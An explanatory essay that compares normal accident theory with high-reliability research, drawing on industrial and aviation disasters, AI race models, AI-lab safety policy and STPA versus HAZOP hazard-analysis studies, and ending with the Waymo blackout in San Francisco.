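The second premise follows partly from the number of possible combinations. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three, which are too many for any analyst to study beforehand. If each group of three had a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing together dangerously, one would do so about every six years.

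Perrow also thought that the two properties require opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, while a tightly coupled system needs rehearsed responses under central control. He held to his conclusion after the Fukushima nuclear accident, writing in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

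Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling increase risk but reject the fifth premise. They agree that extra devices can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections or leave more time between steps, which often makes the system simpler. This is a good reply where such a design exists, but Perrow's conclusion still holds for any system that cannot do its job without being complex and tightly coupled.

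### The reply from high reliability research

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley and a former Marine Corps attack pilot, noticed that some organisations had far fewer disasters than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. He and his colleagues studied American air traffic control, a Californian electricity company, two aircraft carriers and, later, a nuclear power station. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how three senior researchers followed the carriers over three years. They went to sea for five to ten days at a time, learned jobs on board and typed up notes every few hours.

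They found organisations whose members treated safety and performance as joint priorities, studied every mishap and kept people and equipment in reserve. Senior officers ran routine work, but the people closest to a problem could act on it without waiting for orders. If these findings are right, an organisation can combine centralised and decentralised management, which Perrow thought incompatible.

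Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations were not the kind Perrow meant. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's officers can postpone flying in bad weather. The researchers who studied these organisations had also written that staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which can't be true of an interactively complex system. These objections are strong, and they mean that the success of air traffic control supports Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling.

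The definition of high reliability was weak too. One of the researchers, Karlene Roberts, suggested counting how many times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. An organisation with one disaster per 10,000 opportunities has one every 27 years if an opportunity comes once a day, but one a week if it comes every minute.

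La Porte denied that he was contradicting Perrow. According to Bourrier, the political scientist Scott Sagan, who later warned about extra guards, set the two theories against each other in 1993. The Berkeley group had deliberately chosen organisations with excellent records, never claimed that they were typical, and offered no recommendations. Companies and hospitals later used the name "high-reliability organisation" as a label of excellence.

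### What could decide between them

Both sides can explain away awkward cases. Perrow can say that an organisation with a clean record has not had its accident yet, and his opponents can say that any organisation that has a disaster was never highly reliable. Researchers would need many years of data to settle the dispute, because ruling out a rate of one disaster in 200 plant-years with 95 per cent confidence takes about 600 plant-years without one. Observing two carriers for three years provides only six carrier-years.

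A better test would score plants for complexity and coupling before anyone looked at their accident records, and count smaller accidents, which happen more often. It would also compare organisations that run the same technology. If their records were alike, the technology would matter most, as Perrow thought. Bourrier's own fieldwork at nuclear power stations counts against that. Staff often adjusted the rules informally at some plants and rarely did at others, which she attributes to how the plants organised their work. She did not show that these differences changed the number of accidents.

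*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that researchers had published very few tests of Perrow's theory since 1984. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, compared 70 American refineries over five years and found a statistically significant relationship (*p* = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf suggests that managers can tighten coupling by cutting budgets. Despite the paper's title, this supports both sides, because coupling matters, as Perrow said, but an organisation has some control over it. However, the study covered leaks, and a refinery that leaks often may not be the most likely to explode.

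### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Perrow's theory concerns failures that people cannot foresee, but engineers had been documenting the fault that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets.

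In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a process she calls the *normalisation of deviance*. The design of the space shuttle's booster joints allowed for no erosion of the O-rings that sealed them. When engineers first found some, they treated it as a warning, analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. After the next flight returned safely, they came to expect that amount of erosion. When they found more, they repeated the process with that amount as the new baseline. They held the required reviews and recorded their reasons, so an auditor who checked only whether they followed procedure would have found little wrong.

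Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised one of these reasons. Gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and NASA had described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that a ring designed not to erode had no safety factor once it eroded. He also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers' estimates were nearer 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident, but by the method used earlier for test runs, that record cannot rule out a failure rate of 12 per cent.

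On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold for the seals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how pressure to launch had reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers now had to show that a flight was unsafe rather than that it was safe.

They could have made a better case with data that NASA already had. In the discussion that evening, people compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and found no clear pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63 °F (17 °C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

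Vaughan concluded that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe. The commission was harsher on Thiokol's managers, who it said had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. Both accounts can be right, because years of accepted erosion explain why the risk looked tolerable, and the customer's wishes help to explain why the managers changed their minds that night.

### When the measure replaces the purpose

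Unlike NASA's engineers, BP was not measuring the right part at its refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005 operators there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring at least 170, according to Perrow (2011).

The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and far below the industry average, although three workers died in accidents there that year. An independent panel under James Baker, a former Secretary of State, concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence of *process safety*, which means keeping dangerous materials contained. Most of the injuries counted in such a rate are falls and cut hands, and the handrails and gloves that prevent them don't stop a tower from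 overflowing.

Minor injuries can fall while the risk of a major accident rises. Suppose a site has 20 minor injuries a year and, on average, one explosion every 100 years that kills 15 people. Managers halve the minor injuries with a campaign about footwear and ladders. They also cut maintenance, which doubles the chance of an explosion. Expected deaths rise from 0.15 to 0.30 a year, but about 49 years out of 50 will pass without an explosion, and in those years the managers will see only that injuries have halved.

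Kroll and colleagues describe a wider form of this problem, in which staff carry out risk management for its own sake and it no longer reduces risk. A bonus for a low injury rate gives a manager a reason to do this.

The Safety Board counted eight incidents involving the same vent system at Texas City in about ten years before the explosion, and found that operators had routinely overfilled the tower during start-ups. An auditor who asked about escapes of flammable material rather than injuries would have had plenty to report. A columnist in Chemical Processing's *Operator Training* argues that an audit just before the explosion would have found things to improve but no clear signal of catastrophe. That may be true in the sense that an audit could not have shown when the explosion would happen.

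### Assurance that sets out to confirm safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably reached a nearby hot air pipe. Less than two years earlier, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence to find dangers of this kind.

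Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, wrote in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had no reason to look hard, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed it over, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still unresolved. Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made this clear to its customer, and that neither the customer nor its independent adviser had checked properly.

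A review of this kind can find some faults and still provide almost no evidence of safety. Suppose one aircraft type in ten has a fatal design fault, and reviewers approve 99 per cent of the sound types. If reviewers who expect good news also approve 90 per cent of the faulty types, their approval reduces the probability of a fault only from 10 per cent to 9.2 per cent. If reviewers who look for reasons to say no approve only 20 per cent of the faulty types, the probability falls to 2.2 per cent, but the signed approval looks the same in both cases.

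Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people closer to the aircraft write and use them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

### Pilots and inspectors in the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled.

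Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure condition because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. Regulators allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, flies about a million hours a year, so it could have ten such events a year and still comply. The fleet would have about one crash a century if crews recovered from 999 events in 1,000, but one a year if they recovered from nine in ten. The rating also allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor, which the rules would have forbidden if the failure had been rated catastrophic.

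The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface alone. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms the fault would set off. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

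Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the good record of a similar system on a military tanker, though the two systems differed in important ways. Boeing was making the fourth assumption, that the conditions of use had not changed.

The FAA did not catch these problems partly because it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees acting as its representatives. Barkett and colleagues note that trust built up over decades had replaced independent checking, much as in the confidence trap, and that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. The House committee treated the aircraft's compliance with the rules as evidence that the rules were inadequate. But an expert committee appointed by the Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that delegation was generally effective and should continue with improvements. The FAA can't employ enough specialists to check every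 drawing itself, so the practical question is which assumptions someone outside the manufacturer should always check. Assumptions about pilots' reaction times would be a good candidate.

### When rivals spend safety on speed

Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus. Competition of this kind can cancel out an improvement in safety even when everybody understands the risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to use a new technology such as an AI weapon. Each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

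A simplified case uses numbers from the draft but leaves out the waiting and learning. An attempt with the cautious version wins 45 per cent of the time, causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. An attempt with the powerful version achieves nothing only 5 per cent of the time. The rivals keep trying until one wins or a disaster occurs, and the one with the more powerful version goes first. A disaster lowers each rival's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by 0.3.

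If both states are cautious, the race ends in disaster 10 per cent of the time and each state loses 45 per cent of the time. The expected harm to each is 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.235. If only one state switches to the powerful version, its expected harm is about 0.015 plus the probability that this version causes a disaster. A state is therefore better off switching if that probability is below about 22 per cent, and then both states switch.

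| Disaster risk per attempt, powerful version | Version both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Cautious | 10% |
| 21% | Powerful | 22% |
| 15% | Powerful | 16% |
| 9% | Powerful | 9% |

If researchers reduced the risk of the powerful version from 23 to 21 per cent, the chance of disaster would more than double. The risk would have to fall below 9.5 per cent to make the race safer than it was at the start. At 23 per cent, each state stays cautious only if it expects the other to. Like the draft, the table is based on the safest stable outcome. In the full model, where one state is ahead, both states use their most powerful version when its risk is below about 17 per cent, and neither does when the risk is above about 20 per cent.

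Total risk rises only under certain conditions:

- The rivals must still be holding back. If they already use the most powerful version, making it safer simply reduces the risk.
- The improvement must be large enough to tempt them but too small to make up for their recklessness.
- The cautious version must be fairly safe and moderately effective, or the rivals have little caution to give up.
- Losing must be bad, but not as bad as a disaster. Greater hostility never makes the race safer, but bitter rivals are more likely to be reckless already, and in that case safety research helps.

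These players are governments. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model of competing companies, in which competition usually reduces the benefit of safety research and can cancel it. Risk increases overall only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The app's developers consider this "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

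*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for the commercial prize. In the main scenario, racing leads to a catastrophe 75 per cent of the time. Requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety research, up from 5 per cent, reduces this to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on how much they put into making AI more capable reduces it to 4.1 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption borrowed from another group's scenario, so only the comparison is informative. It suggests that safety work helps but leaves most of the danger if nothing limits the race. Gan applies this to the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so a company could pass every audit and race as hard as before.

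There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that a rival who is behind but still has a chance of winning can be the most dangerous. But participants in a game risk far less than a company or a country does.

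### The same pattern in AI laboratories?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from earlier disasters now operate together in the companies that build the most advanced AI:

- **Production pressure.** Companies compete to release models first, so staff who want a delay have to justify it.
- **False assurance from past success.** Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.
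- **Structural secrecy.** Safety and product teams work separately, and warnings may not reach the people who decide on a release. Several safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that products came first.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Companies write their own safety policies, carry out the tests and judge the results, as Boeing's employees did for the FAA.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. They chose disasters that had been investigated in unusual detail, and these cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. Resignations and revised policies are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations that are learning in difficult conditions. Nobody has a measure for a language model that is as clear as the erosion engineers could measure on an O-ring. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA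 or Boeing did, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

One suggested way to tell whether companies are learning or normalising deviance is to look at when they change their safety policies. Companies that are learning would be expected to change their policies when new safety findings appear, while those normalising deviance would be expected to relax them when competitors advance.

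Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided an example in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports instead. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a risk very close to what Vaughan described at NASA. He told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

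This revision looks more like normalisation than learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because it makes a pause depend on what competitors do. But Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, so outsiders could dispute it at once. Gan's model partly supports the company's argument. In the model, when one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. The risk still falls, so the model does not show that pausing alone is useless. One revision is too little to establish a pattern. To do that, researchers would have to compare the dates of many revisions at several companies with those of rivals' releases and new safety findings.

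## Do systems methods find hazards that traditional methods miss?

Even an honest reviewer with the authority to delay a release can act only on hazards that somebody has identified. Leveson and Thomas claimed in their 2018 handbook that in every comparison, STPA had found all the causes of accidents that traditional methods found, and many more. If they are right, the weakest of the four assumptions behind many calculated failure probabilities is that the specification covers the hazards.

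Few published comparisons come close to the fair test described earlier, in which both teams have the same information and time, and researchers also count each team's mistakes.

### A fire at a fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and others the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. It examined a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, a team of experienced specialists carried out a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked it for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about matters such as alarms, automatic cut-outs, procedures and loss of flow.

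The plant later had a hydrogen fire. A valve supplying seal gas, which prevents leaks around moving parts, should have closed when a reactor called the methanator shut down, but the HAZOP team had not identified this requirement.

After the fire, a second team applied STPA to the same system. According to Leveson, its members knew nothing about the fire and used only information from before the plant started up. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrections made after it. The team had less than half as many people and less than half as much time as the HAZOP team. Its members also knew the plant less well, though they could ask questions during the analysis.

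John Thomas appears to have co-written the study. He also wrote the handbook with Leveson and developed the method further in his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. Both he and Leveson have a professional interest in the outcome, although Leveson declares no financial interest. A developer's involvement doesn't make the result wrong, and applying STPA requires someone who knows it well.

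A bigger problem is that the researchers chose a plant where an incident had already happened. Suppose a plant has 100 serious hazards, and HAZOP and STPA would each find 90 of them, independently of each other. A HAZOP team finds 90 and engineers correct them all. Any accident must then come from the ten that the team missed, and STPA would find about nine of those. A researcher who started from an accident would usually conclude that STPA was better, although the two methods are equally good. If the plant had used STPA first, the researcher would usually conclude that HAZOP was better.

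The study shows that STPA can find a serious hazard after a careful HAZOP. No fresh HAZOP team looked for the same hazard, so we don't know whether one would have found it too. Leveson lists 11 kinds of weakness that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, including conflicting commands from two controllers and shared causes that disable backup equipment. She does not say how many recommendations the STPA team made, or whether the HAZOP found anything that STPA missed.

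### Two lists for one braking system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), who had not developed STPA, found a smaller difference between the methods. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, they studied a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman found 22 hazards using STPA, and Beer, a testing consultant with 20 years' industry experience, found 21 using FMEA.

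The lists overlapped only in part. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA ones, because two of Sulaman's entries were broad enough to cover two of Beer's each. That left 11 hazards that only STPA had found and eight that only FMEA had found. (A diagram in the paper gives nine for STPA, apparently by subtracting 13 from 22.)

Both lists had important gaps. Beer's omitted the car braking for no reason, which could cause the car behind to hit it. Sulaman's omitted a failure to switch between automatic and manual braking, which Beer gave one of his higher risk scores. STPA's supporters would expect the method to find this hazard, because it arises where the driver and the automation share control. The handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find is therefore too strong.

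The kinds of hazards on the two lists also differed less than the theory behind STPA would suggest. Eight of the 11 hazards unique to STPA involved software, as did five of the eight unique to FMEA. Two of the STPA hazards, and none of the FMEA ones, concerned interactions between components. Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system. However, STPA described causes in more detail, especially for lost or delayed signals.

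Leveson complains that published comparisons often use simple systems and inexperienced STPA analysts. Both complaints are partly fair here, because the researchers deliberately chose a simple system and Sulaman had at most five years of research experience. Thomas also says analysts need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. However, STPA's supporters could dismiss any unfavourable result by blaming the analysts' inexperience. Researchers can prevent that by agreeing on the analysts' qualifications before the trial.

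The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. STPA found 13 of the 21 FMEA hazards, or 62 per cent. If it also found 62 per cent of all the hazards, its list of 22 suggests a total of about 36. FMEA found half of the STPA hazards, so the same calculation with its list of 21 gives a total of 42. The two lists together contain 30, which leaves perhaps six to 12 that neither analyst found. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish they catch a second time. It assumes that the two searches are independent. If some hazards are hard for everyone to spot, as some inputs were hard for all the teams in Knight and Leveson's software experiment, the true number is higher.

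### Other comparisons and what they cost

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American organisation funded largely by electricity companies, compared STPA with older methods for digital controls in nuclear power stations. Leveson says that only STPA found the cause of a real plant incident that the analysts had not been told about. This result is useful support because EPRI did not invent STPA, but the test, like the fertiliser study, began with an incident that had already happened.

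Academic comparisons also tend to favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours it over functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask how each function of a system could fail. *Review of the safety engineering techniques for a complex ship system* finds STPA more suitable for complex ships than traditional methods, but more complicated and resource-intensive. Leveson says that comparisons in other industries have found STPA needs fewer resources, particularly once analysts have experience with it. Both could be true, because the resources needed depend on the analysts' skill and how deeply they analyse each scenario.

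Some comparisons are only teaching examples. In a presentation that applies STPA, HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system, Thomas (2020) warns that he selected the STPA results to show the main differences between the methods. Such examples can explain what STPA does, but they don't show how often it outperforms the other methods.

Process safety engineers recognise gaps in their own methods too. *Beyond HAZOP* lists scenarios that the traditional approach commonly misses, such as the loss of a service throughout a plant or a combination of states that are each safe on their own.

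A conference report from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers describes the explosion of an oil tank at an ammonia plant 30 minutes after a power cut. Oil vapour, probably containing hydrogen, ignited when air with extra oxygen entered the tank. A leaking lid and a missing automatic stop on a nitrogen compressor contributed. According to the report, a HAZOP is very unlikely to identify this scenario because teams don't usually consider two faults at once ("double jeopardy").

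Ignoring double faults saves a lot of time, and it is reasonable if the faults are rare and independent. Two such faults, each present on one day in 1,000, will coincide on about one day in a million. But if nobody notices or repairs a leaking lid, that fault is present every day, and the combination becomes as common as the other fault alone. The rule depends on the second assumption, that engineers know how failures depend on each other.

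### Would another analyst get the same result?

Sulaman's and Beer's lists might have differed just as much if both had used FMEA. To separate the method's effect from the analyst's effect, researchers need several people to use the same method, or the same people to use it twice.

Adam Hulme, Paul Salmon and colleagues took the second approach in a study published in *Ergonomics*. They tested STPA, NET-HARMS and a version of EAST in which analysts "break" the links in a network. They measured how closely analysts' results agreed when they repeated an analysis, and how well those results matched experts' results. Agreement was weak to moderate on both measures for all three methods. STPA identified the most risks, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. This result is more credible because Salmon helped develop NET-HARMS and had no obvious reason to want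 it.

The researchers used signal detection theory, which scores judgements by counting false alarms as well as correct answers. Suppose experts decide that 40 out of 100 possible risks are real. One analyst lists 90 risks, 36 of them real, and another lists 30, 24 of them real. The first has found 90 per cent of the real risks and the second 60 per cent, but false alarms make up 60 per cent of the first list and 20 per cent of the second. A company with plenty of time might prefer the first analyst, while one that can investigate only 30 risks would be better off with the second.

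Sulaman and colleagues counted the hazards each method found, but not false alarms. Even a study that counts false alarms relies on its experts to identify the real hazards. If they all miss one, an analyst who finds it will be recorded as raising a false alarm.

Traditional methods also have weak repeatability. Analysts using THERP on the same task have reached very different results, so this problem is a poor reason to return to the older methods. A better response is to have two people analyse a dangerous system separately before they compare notes.

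### Why engineers still want numbers

Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA has no step for ranking the hazards it finds. An analyst with several hundred scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first.

George Apostolakis, an American nuclear engineer, defended numerical risk assessment in a 2004 article called *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* He argued that analysts who build a full risk model examine thousands of combinations of failures and learn which contribute most to the danger. Designers, managers and regulators can then debate one shared description of the plant. He wanted regulators to have other experts review the assessment and to use it alongside traditional requirements such as safety margins, rather than rely on the numbers alone. He accepted that these assessments dealt poorly with software failures and safety culture.

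Rough estimates can be good enough to rank hazards. Suppose one hazard kills one person every 100 years on average, a second kills five people every 1,000 years, and a third kills 50 people every 100,000 years. The expected deaths per year are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0005. The first hazard is 20 times as bad as the third, so it still ranks higher even if the analyst has overestimated the first and underestimated the third by a factor of four each. But it is only twice as bad as the second, so errors of 50 per cent in opposite directions would reverse their order.

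Numbers also make assumptions easier to challenge. In the earlier example of two cooling pumps, an engineer who thinks a beta factor of 5 per cent is too low can raise it and see how much the result changes. A statement that the plant's controls are adequate is harder to challenge.

Systems researchers reply that numbers can look more precise than they are and misdirect effort. Beer, for example, scored each failure in his FMEA from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplied the three scores. A probability score of 1 stands for 0.01 per cent and a score of 5 for 50 per cent, so a failure that is 5,000 times as likely gets a score only five times as high.

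An attack that impersonates a measuring device scores 15 in this system, despite its maximum severity rating, while a faulty warning to the driver with a moderate severity rating scores 18. The detectability scale, as printed, also gives more points to causes that existing checks are more likely to catch, which would rank hidden faults lower. This may be a mistake in the paper, but a manager who saw only the final scores couldn't notice it.

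Apostolakis defended carefully estimated probabilities, which don't have these particular faults. But even a careful assessment can mislead if analysts leave out whatever they can't estimate. A manager who sees a failure probability for the pumps but none for the software may spend the whole budget on the pumps.

Refusing to use numbers does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to set priorities. Without an explicit estimate, they will rely on a private judgement of what is likely, which is harder for others to check.

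### From hazards found to accidents prevented

A longer list of hazards prevents accidents only if somebody acts on it and the changes don't create worse dangers. None of the comparisons described here measured whether systems analysed with STPA later had fewer accidents.

Claims about prevention therefore rest on judgement. In 1984, a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. A columnist in the Journal of Petroleum Technology believes that STPA would have prevented the disaster and that a typical HAZOP would not. But Leveson notes that the plant had many protective measures, and that economic pressure led to some, such as refrigeration, being switched off. An STPA team might well have warned against this, but nobody can say whether the managers would have paid to keep the refrigeration running. At Moerdijk, Shell did not test the catalyst despite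 having two earlier incidents to learn from.

A direct test would have to be very large. Suppose each plant normally has one major accident every 100 years, and STPA halves that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 plant-years in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could get this by following 470 plants with STPA and 470 without for ten years. They would also have to assign the method at random, because companies that volunteer to try a new safety method may be more careful anyway.

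Counting smaller incidents would be much quicker. If each plant normally has one a year, about 47 plant-years per group would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. But a method that prevents small incidents may not prevent large ones. Leveson warns that leaks, a common indicator at process companies, would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades.

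The same lack of evidence affects HAZOP. Chemical companies have used it for decades, but equipment, training and regulations have also changed in that time. A company choosing between the two methods has some evidence about which hazards each can find and almost none about how many lives each saves.

### Using the methods together

STPA and HAZOP each find hazards that the other misses, so engineers may do better to use both. Chahal and Mohammed (2019), in *Assessment of Hazard Analysis and Implementation of STPA in Process Industry*, note that companies generally carry out a HAZOP when a design is mature. By then, changing a basic requirement is expensive. Analysts can start STPA before anyone has drawn the detailed pipework, use it to write the requirements, and then use a HAZOP to check the finished design.

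EPRI has combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems). Analysts use STPA to look for unsafe control actions by digital equipment, then add them to the plant's fault tree. They may not know how likely an unsafe action is, but they can calculate how much it would increase the plant's risk and therefore how well engineers need to guard against it.

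The two cooling pumps can illustrate such a combination. Suppose the owner now accepts a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, of which the pumps account for 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. An STPA analyst adds another way to lose cooling, in which the controller does not start the pumps because it is using an old temperature reading. This event goes under an OR gate with the pump failures, so its probability must be below 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 20,000 demands. By the 3/*p* rule, testers can show this with 95 per cent confidence if the controller handles about 61,000 simulated demands without failure.

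Both methods were needed, because the fault tree alone would have left out the old reading and STPA alone would not have shown how rare the problem had to be. The tests still depend on how accurate the simulator is. If its programmers assume that temperature readings are always current, the controller could pass all 61,000 tests and still leave the pumps off the first time a real sensor gets stuck.

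## How do the two approaches apply to AI in vehicles, hospitals and laboratories?

AI developers face the same problem as the people who tested the cooling controller, on a larger scale. They can test a driverless car, a medical prediction model or a language model many thousands of times, but they usually test it apart from the fleet, hospital or computer network it will be part of.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

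On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

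The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Waymo (2026) gave these times in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, and that more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

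In its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency, SFMTA, found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. SFMTA accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

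Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem. Suppose that in a blackout each moving car needs a confirmation every 40 minutes. Ten assistants who each take 40 seconds per request can answer 15 a minute. A car tested alone gets its answer in 40 seconds, however many times the test is repeated. But 600 moving cars make 15 requests a minute, which is the most the assistants can answer, so in a larger fleet the extra cars end up standing still.

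| Cars in the blackout | Cars standing still once the queue settles | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 40 seconds |
| 400 | About 7 | Under a minute |
| 800 | 200 | 13 minutes |
| 1,200 | 600 | 40 minutes |

The real queue may have been worse, because stationary cars block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If the obstructions made each moving car in the example request help twice as often, only 300 of the 800 cars could keep moving. Smith suspects that companies treat each car as independent when they should treat it as part of a larger system, though he was speculating before Waymo had published its account.

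Two of the four assumptions behind a calculated failure probability were false here. The cars' failures depended on each other, because they all relied on the same assistants. The conditions of use had also changed. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmations during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

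Traditional engineers could have predicted the queue of requests to Waymo's assistants. For more than a century, telephone companies have calculated how many operators they need, and Waymo could have tested its assistants with a flood of simulated requests. But someone first had to decide to test the whole fleet, and a systems analysis makes that more likely. An analyst using STPA would list "confirm that the car can go" as a control action and ask what happens if it comes too late. Waiting is the cautious choice for one car, but hundreds of waiting cars can block an ambulance. Crash statistics would not count that as harm by a driverless car.

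The analyst would also look at how outsiders reach the company. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that day and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. SFMTA reports similar trouble on 8 June 2025, when five calls lasting 38 minutes in total brought no effective response. Long waits on that hotline could have served as a leading indicator six months before the power cut.

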